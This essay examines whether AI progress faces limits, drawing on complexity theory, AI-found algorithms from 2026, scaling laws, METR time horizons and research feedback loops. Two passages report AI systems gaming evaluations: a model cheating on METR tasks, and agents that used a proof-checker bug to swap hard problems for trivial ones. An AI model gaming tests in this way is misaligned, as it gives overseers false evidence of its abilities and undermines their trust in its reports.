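For example, suppose all 16 four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, and you have seen 0, 0, 0. One of the two remaining sequences ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any rule for guessing the last digit is right half the time, whether it continues the pattern or breaks it.

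The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner can succeed without some assumptions about the world. They treat all possible sequences of observations as equally likely, and in a world like that, people would be no better at learning than worms. Nearly all of those sequences are noise, and fewer than one in a thousand can be generated by a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. Our world is far more regular, so a learner that expects the right kinds of regularity will beat one that doesn't. People got their assumptions from evolution, and these are unlikely to be the best possible ones for chemistry or number theory.

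### The best possible agent

Legg and Hutter's score adds up an agent's rewards over all tasks a computer could simulate. It avoids this tie by giving simpler tasks more weight. A task whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. With that weighting, some agents score higher than others, and the theoretical agent AIXI scores highest.

1. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, including how they produce rewards, and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability.
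2. After each observation, it lowers the probability of programs that predicted something else.
3. It works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each remaining program, and takes the first step of whichever course has the highest expected total.
4. It observes what happens and repeats the process.

AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so, but only when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later.

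Even AIXI has to learn from experience. Ray Solomonoff proved that when this way of learning is used to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, its total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is no worse than that of about 1,400 50/50 predictions, however long the sequence continues. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is best only on average. A specialised system may well beat it at a particular set of tasks.

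The halting problem makes it impossible for any computer to run AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and evaluating one requires computing its output. But some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all.

Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, so every decision takes roughly t × 2^l steps. A 100-bit limit allows about 10^30 programs. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a computer a million times more powerful could consider programs only 20 bits longer, about two and a half letters of text. Genewein and colleagues conclude that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

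This applies to brute force, though, and successful AI systems don't work that way. Genewein and colleagues point out that just giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, even chess, and that the large gains come from searching more cleverly. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading conventional chess engine in 2017 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a large model to predict text may be a practical way to approximate AIXI's predictions, but they say the arguments for this are incomplete and inconclusive.

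### Problems that outgrow computers

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You can quickly check any given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible set of 300, and there are far too many sets to try.

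P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of problems, including Fortnow's, are "NP-complete", meaning that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

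The table shows why the growth rate matters. In each row, a computer can now handle problems of size 100.

| Steps needed at size n | Size with a million times the computing power |
|---|---|
| n | 100 million |
| n² | 100,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 120 |

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against an intelligence explosion, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam observes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times over since chemists began to simulate molecules in the 1950s, yet the simulations are still hard. He thinks designing a mind is probably similar, so that a mind of intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1.

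Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much design work, but the mind it designs will be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. One of Naam's readers tried various growth rates in a spreadsheet, and at almost every rate steeper than a straight line, the improvements shrank and the AI leveled off.

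### Gwern's replies

Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of steps. Most important tasks belong to the hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than others can. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term effects. Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

Most of the hardness results are worst-case bounds, which apply to the hardest possible inputs, and they assume that you want an exact answer. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery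 company.

Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, has since also proved easier in practice than the worst case suggests. Finding the best shape for an arbitrary chain of amino acids may be exponentially hard, but AlphaFold mainly has to handle chains found in living things. These usually fold reliably because evolution has removed many that don't.

Gwern adds that people can often change the problem. A self-driving car can use laser sensors if it sees less well than a human driver, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for the robots to follow.

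Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate even if one is a thousand times faster. The faster one can also buy more computers, whereas Naam's spreadsheet holds the amount of computation fixed. Gwern notes that the 70% figure can't be literally true, since an AI could always produce a mind as intelligent as itself by making a copy. This rules out the idea that each generation would be less intelligent than the last, but not Naam's worry that each improvement could be harder than the one before.

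Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 with Komodo, a chess program rated 3,358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo 94% of the points. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Similarly, an investor who earns one percentage point more a year than everyone else, or a shipping company that cuts its costs by 1%, can pull far ahead over time.

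Gwern's comparison with animals seems the most persuasive argument. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at hunting. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet people went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. If returns diminish as steeply as Naam thinks, they did so throughout our own evolution, and we still became much more powerful than cats.

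Encryption is a harder case for Gwern. Its designers choose problems that are hard on typical inputs, and a key that is 99% correct is useless. Gwern answers that spies rarely need to solve the mathematical problem, because they can steal the key, intercept the computer in the post or find a mistake in the software. This may often work, but it depends on somebody having left a weakness that spies can exploit.

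Gwern's replies show that complexity theory gives no reason to expect a ceiling near human level. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, and that robots could defeat us with imperfect methods that were merely better than ours. These arguments don't show that intelligence is easy to increase, and Gwern accepts that estimating how much an AI could gain from more resources would take a much more detailed analysis.

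### A limit that wasn't there

A couple is choosing wedding guests from n candidates. Each relative makes three demands, such as "invite Anna" or "don't invite Bob", and will be satisfied if the couple meets at least one of them. Deciding whether any guest list would satisfy every relative is a version of 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. The couple could try all 2^n guest lists, which for 100 candidates is about 10^30.

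Better methods have existed for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps, or roughly 10^21 for 100 guests. But each extra guest still multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than zero. Most experts came to believe it and used it to derive limits for many other problems.

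AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of its model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words). An OpenAI model independently found a similar algorithm, which the company announced on 26 October. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

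Leaving aside a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))) steps,

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c you choose. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.46 for 10^100, before the constant.

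In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used the settings in OpenAI's paper to work out how large a problem must be before the algorithm saves any time. He found that the version with the best theoretical speed does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. For the simpler version in the paper's main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Both versions therefore try every combination on any problem that could fit in a computer's memory.

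Other researchers soon published simpler proofs, but Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that no version will ever beat CDCL, the method used in today's practical 3-SAT programs. When CDCL reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it and never tries that combination again. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman. The limits that researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

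Two similar beliefs were disproved within weeks. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Experts thought that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that is about 1% fewer steps if the constant factors are equal.

William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had listed his reasons for believing in these limits two years earlier. One was that many people had tried to beat them and failed, though he admitted this wasn't mathematical evidence. That reason now looks even weaker, because an AI might succeed where humans failed.

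### Limits that AI proved

A month later, AI systems showed that other suspected limits are real. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both extend to tables with n rows and n columns, and their number of terms grows very quickly with n. A computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps by Gaussian elimination, which simplifies the table by repeatedly subtracting a multiple of one row from another. These subtractions leave the determinant unchanged because of its minus signs, but they usually change the permanent. The best known method for finding the permanent takes about 2^n steps.

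In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent really is harder. Roughly, VP is the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The conjecture is that VP ≠ VNP, and computer scientists regarded it as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs.

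Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two bounds. Under Anthropic's, which is slightly stronger, computing the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω stands for at least some constant multiple. This is more than any polynomial. Leaving out the constant, it equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit but so slowly that it only reaches 3 when the table has 134 million rows. The bound therefore gives programmers no new practical reason to give up on large permanents, beyond the one they already had from the 2^n method.

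The next day OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard theoretical model. The transform breaks a signal, such as a second of sound, into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, needs about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI had already found a method in October that needs very slightly fewer, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense".

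*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI's result applies to linear circuits, in which each gate multiplies two inputs or earlier results by fixed numbers and adds them. OpenAI proved that the best such circuit for the Fourier transform of N samples needs about N√(log N) gates, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of log N. So the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which uses about N log N gates, isn't optimal, and no future AI, however intelligent, will find a linear circuit with substantially fewer gates than the new one. For a million samples, √(log N) is about 4.5 and log N is about 20, but these figures leave out constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain.

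Experts had also been too optimistic about some limits. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that computers could multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in little more than n² operations. OpenAI proved that doing this with ordinary arithmetic requires about n^2.25 operations, which is how many a method it had found in October uses.

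Few of these discoveries have made computers faster at anything useful. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik 2026), a post by a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes most of the recent AI-found algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they are faster only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. A better growth rate therefore doesn't necessarily make a program faster in practice. Proving that a problem is hard also has no effect on the speed of existing programs.

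### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. The proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle it, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow gives the example that checking whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, but a computer can quickly check whether an arithmetic circuit can ever output a nonzero number. If it can, random inputs will almost certainly produce one.

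Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% when VP ≠ VNP was proved. They disagree about how soon a proof will come. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he feels for the first time that one "is not far". Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because mathematicians would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that. There is some reason to be cautious about Fortnow's forecast, because he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he acknowledges that he failed to imagine it would soon be finding proofs itself.

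Whether P = NP might not matter much in practice. If P = NP, the fastest algorithm could still take n^1000 steps, too many to be practical. If P ≠ NP, algorithms like CDCL will still solve most of the cases people need solved. Fortnow now asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do by other means.

Encryption is the exception because much of modern encryption is secure only if certain problems are hard. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's assault on the impossible* that AI had not publicly broken any widely used form of encryption. The day before, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical result on code-breaking that poses no immediate danger to systems in use. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous results but had no specific information about them. He still thought it would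 be astonishingly good luck if every current code survived.

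## Whether more compute and research bring diminishing returns

Progress in AI could slow down even if no theorem or law of physics stops it, because each improvement could take more chips, data or researchers than the one before. Developers already see diminishing returns on one measure, a language model's error in predicting text. It is much less clear whether the model's abilities follow the same curve, partly because people disagree about how to measure them.

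### The price of a better prediction

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. If it improves to one in four, the loss falls to about 1.4.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to experiments to describe how the loss falls as they add compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when compute was the only constraint, the loss followed

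L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute used for training and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a millionfold. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a millionfold increase would take six years. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

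Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into their formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the error that comes from too little training. E is the irreducible error, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can deduce which name will follow "My sister is called".

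Hoffmann and colleagues also found a better way to use compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, a little over three. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and four times as much training data. It did better on a wide range of tests. A scaling law therefore describes the returns to compute under one training method, and a better method can yield higher returns.

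The irreducible error, E, can make returns look worse than they are. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and E is 1.7. Removing half of the reducible error would lower the loss only to 1.85. That small drop may include improvements on the hardest predictions, such as the next line of a proof or the result of an experiment. A model that predicted those as well as possible would need to know far more than most of the people who wrote the text. E limits how well any model can predict text, but reaching that limit could take abilities well above human level.

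The formula is also less reliable far from the experiments it was based on. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it fits Hoffmann and colleagues' own models well, but its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute grows. E also seems to depend partly on the method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that fill in missing words throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. The exponents are similar, but E is higher, which it shouldn't be if it measured only how unpredictable the text is.

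Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, partly explain why a language model's loss falls at the rate it does as training data grows. They measured how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these two properties alone, they predicted how the loss would fall with more data, and their predictions closely matched the results of models they trained on two collections of text. This suggests that the structure of language partly determines how quickly returns to data diminish. Returns could diminish at a different rate for other kinds of learning.

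Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute. These stages often involve reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Developers can also let a finished model think for longer about each problem. Genewein and colleagues think this helps only up to a point, because performance levels off fairly quickly. That may already be less true than it was. Claude wrote 14 million tokens before it found its algorithm for 3-SAT, so long thinking helps with at least some hard problems.

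### Fewer mistakes, longer tasks

Most people who use AI care about whether it can finish a job, which may depend on the loss in a complicated way. Suppose a job has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. The length of job that it completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Steps completed half the time |
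|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

Each row of the table multiplies the length of the job by about ten, even though the model would seem to have almost stopped improving on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress.

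The calculation doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute, however. When mistakes are rare, halving their rate doubles the length of the job an AI can complete. If the rate of mistakes fell as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues' loss, doubling that length would still take a million times the compute. The gain from more compute therefore depends on how fast the rate of mistakes falls, which the formula doesn't specify.

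The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the job and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every round they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first round, but within 15 rounds even the best model in this experiment was getting fewer than half of its totals right. Larger models stayed accurate for many more rounds than smaller ones.

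The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because their earlier mistakes led to more. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier rounds, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem and could do far more steps in a single reply. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

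The experiment used 2025 models and tested only whether they could follow a plan, not whether they could think of one. Still, making the models larger had not removed this weakness, while using them differently did, which is a reason for caution when progress levels off.

### How long the tasks have become

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, and a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

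1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. It may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are unusually self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

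The results for GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, show that the formula for steps is too simple. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If random slips were the only cause of failure, it should have sometimes succeeded on most of the tasks. Some tasks seem to have been too hard for it, and making fewer slips on each step might not have helped.

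Time horizons have grown quickly and at an accelerating rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too conservative. Measurements METR published in November put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

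Time horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year when they doubled every seven months. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute also grows about tenfold a year, so time horizons have lately grown roughly in proportion to it. The match could be a coincidence, since the two estimates come from different data, but time horizons show no sign yet of diminishing returns.

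METR's time horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In its previous set of 228 tasks, only five took people 16 hours or more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

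Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's November results from a new set of tasks. Some of these take people far longer than the old ones, and some require judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

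METR has seen no slowdown in the trend, so it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the final level. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI hasn't come close to a ceiling on these tasks, but they are little help in estimating how far away one is.

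### One improvement on three scales

Whether returns are diminishing can depend on the units. Chess players use Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which makes the odds, S/(1 − S), equal to 10^(d/400). Ord points out that an Elo rating is just the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 points a year.

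| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected share of points | Gain in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 14 points |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 12 points |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% | 9 points |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 6 points |

Over the same games, a chess program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of the points shows diminishing returns. Ord notes that papers that call progress in computer chess merely linear could just as well have called it exponential.

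One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have no measure of AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra ability. We can often say that one system is better than another, but not how much better, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall depend on the measure.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data from 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

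Some conclusions don't depend on whether we use a measure or its logarithm. For example, if the odds can grow without limit, so can the Elo lead. But a percentage can't exceed 100, so scores that level off near 100 may only show that the test has become too easy. Conversely, Ord warns that a system could have an infinite time horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, and it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

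We can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring how much compute it takes to solve a fixed set of 50 problems. That amount is definite, and we can compare it from year to year without deciding how much intelligence the problems require.

### Research that speeds itself up

Research also seems to bring diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this. Applied to AI, it is

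dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- **L** is the number of researchers, and **δ** is their productivity.
- **λ** is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.
- **β** is greater than 0, and it is higher when ideas become harder to find more quickly.

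With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. But if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers those chips can run, so L is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the research effort by 2^λ, after allowing for duplication, and makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal (exponential growth), and falls if β is greater.

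For example, suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, and the first doubling takes a year. The second then takes about ten months and the third about eight. Infinitely many doublings fit into about five years and four months from the start, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. If β is 1.1 instead, the second doubling takes about 15 months and the third about 18.

Genewein and colleagues call sustained accelerating growth a strong assumption, and cite the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest of the process, and that exponentially better hardware has historically brought only roughly linear gains in abilities such as chess. Ord's point about Elo weakens the last argument, because the gains are linear only on that scale.

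Ideas getting harder to find needn't by itself prevent progress from accelerating either. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip (A) doubled about 20 times in about 40 years, while the number of researchers (L) doubled just over four times. In Jones's equation, growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so λ must have been nearly five times β. If the researchers had been programs whose number doubled each time the transistor count did, progress would have sped up enormously. However, the chip industry also built ever more expensive factories, which this calculation leaves out, so the true ratio was probably lower.

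*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) makes the case for acceleration by applying much the same test to AI software. If the software's efficiency has grown about threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, λ is greater than β as long as research effort grew less than threefold a year. Eth and Davidson think this condition may well hold, but research effort is hard to measure and the estimates are rough. Tadepalli's simulations don't settle the question either, since AI research kept accelerating in 49% of them.

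Thorstad's point about slow parts is harder to answer. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but Jones's equation includes only the number of researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, a million artificial researchers have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before. Genewein and colleagues accept that even digital researchers will have to wait for experiments, which keep getting larger. They reply that better researchers may need fewer experiments, and that more efficient software reduces the computation each one needs.

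Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily extra research labour could make up for a shortage of compute. Labour could replace compute quite easily under one reasonable method, but hardly at all under another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. There is too little data so far to choose between the two results.

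A heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 suggested, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be a large effect, but a constant doubling doesn't show that λ is greater than β. For that, the speed-up would have to keep growing as AI improved, without additional chips.

### How fast the loop could go

Infinite efficiency after five years and four months is impossible. Ord traces such predictions to the assumption that improvements feed back into research continuously. In reality, each round of improvement takes some minimum time. If that is a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite no matter how large the improvements are.

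Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time would be possible if and only if two conditions hold. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds.

1. The lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to one year. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't meet it, because they shrink towards zero so slowly that their total eventually exceeds any number. Rounds must therefore become shorter quickly and without limit, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

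He thinks it more plausible that progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and the rounds become shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually level off near some ceiling. For example, if each round improves AI by 20%, AI becomes 1.44 times as capable each year with six-month rounds and about nine times as capable with one-month rounds.

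The second exponential phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage improvement. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord also warns that observers couldn't tell from early measurements how the process would end. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look explosive, but growth could follow that pattern forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth could also stop early, because returns needn't continue beyond the range people have measured.

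### Running short of data and good tests

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop progress beyond human level. Besides harder research and the abstraction barrier, the bottlenecks are the money and natural resources needed, the limits of neural networks, a shortage of data, a shortage of good tests, and deliberate slowdowns. The researchers don't know which would slow progress and which would halt it for years.

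Spending on AI hardware is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise almost a hundredfold in five years, which the economy could support only if AI earned enormous returns. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate. A millionfold increase would then take about nine years instead of six.

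Training data could run short because models have grown faster than the supply of new human writing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers may use up the suitable human writing within this decade. AI can produce more text, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and may get worse.

A better method is to spend compute on improving a model's output before training on it. AlphaZero learned games this way. It used its network to guide a search for good moves, trained the network on the results, and searched again with the improved network. Similarly, a language model can work on a problem for a long time, and developers can train the next model on the answers that turn out to be right. Simulations can also supply data where they are accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without being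 a fundamental barrier.

That method requires some way to tell which answers are right. The rules of chess determine who won, and a computer can check a proof in Lean, but nobody has a similar test for a research strategy or a philosophical argument. Ord thinks progress might level off in such areas even with unlimited compute. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks fit this worry, though one set of results isn't enough to tell whether the gap will last.

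Even an automatic test can fail if AI systems find a flaw in it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that it could use a bug in the proof checker to replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly began using the trick on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

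Training on results like these would reward cheating instead of mathematics. The danger grows as AI improves, because more capable systems are better at finding flaws and people are less able to check their work. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write new tests, or judging systems by whether they make real scientific discoveries. But METR's staff found no use for the tests AI designed for them in 2026, and discoveries can take years to confirm.

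## How far machines have passed humans in particular tasks

If humans were near the upper limit of intelligence, machines would narrowly overtake them in one task after another and then stop improving. Board games are a good test of this because perfect play exists even when nobody knows what it is. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve. Nobody has solved chess, but most experts believe it is also a draw.

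### Chess and Go

By 1985 chess computers had an Elo rating of about 1,800, the level of an average club player. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) puts the best engines close to 4,000 and Magnus Carlsen at about 2,900. With a rating gap of 1,100, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a thousand games against one of these engines.

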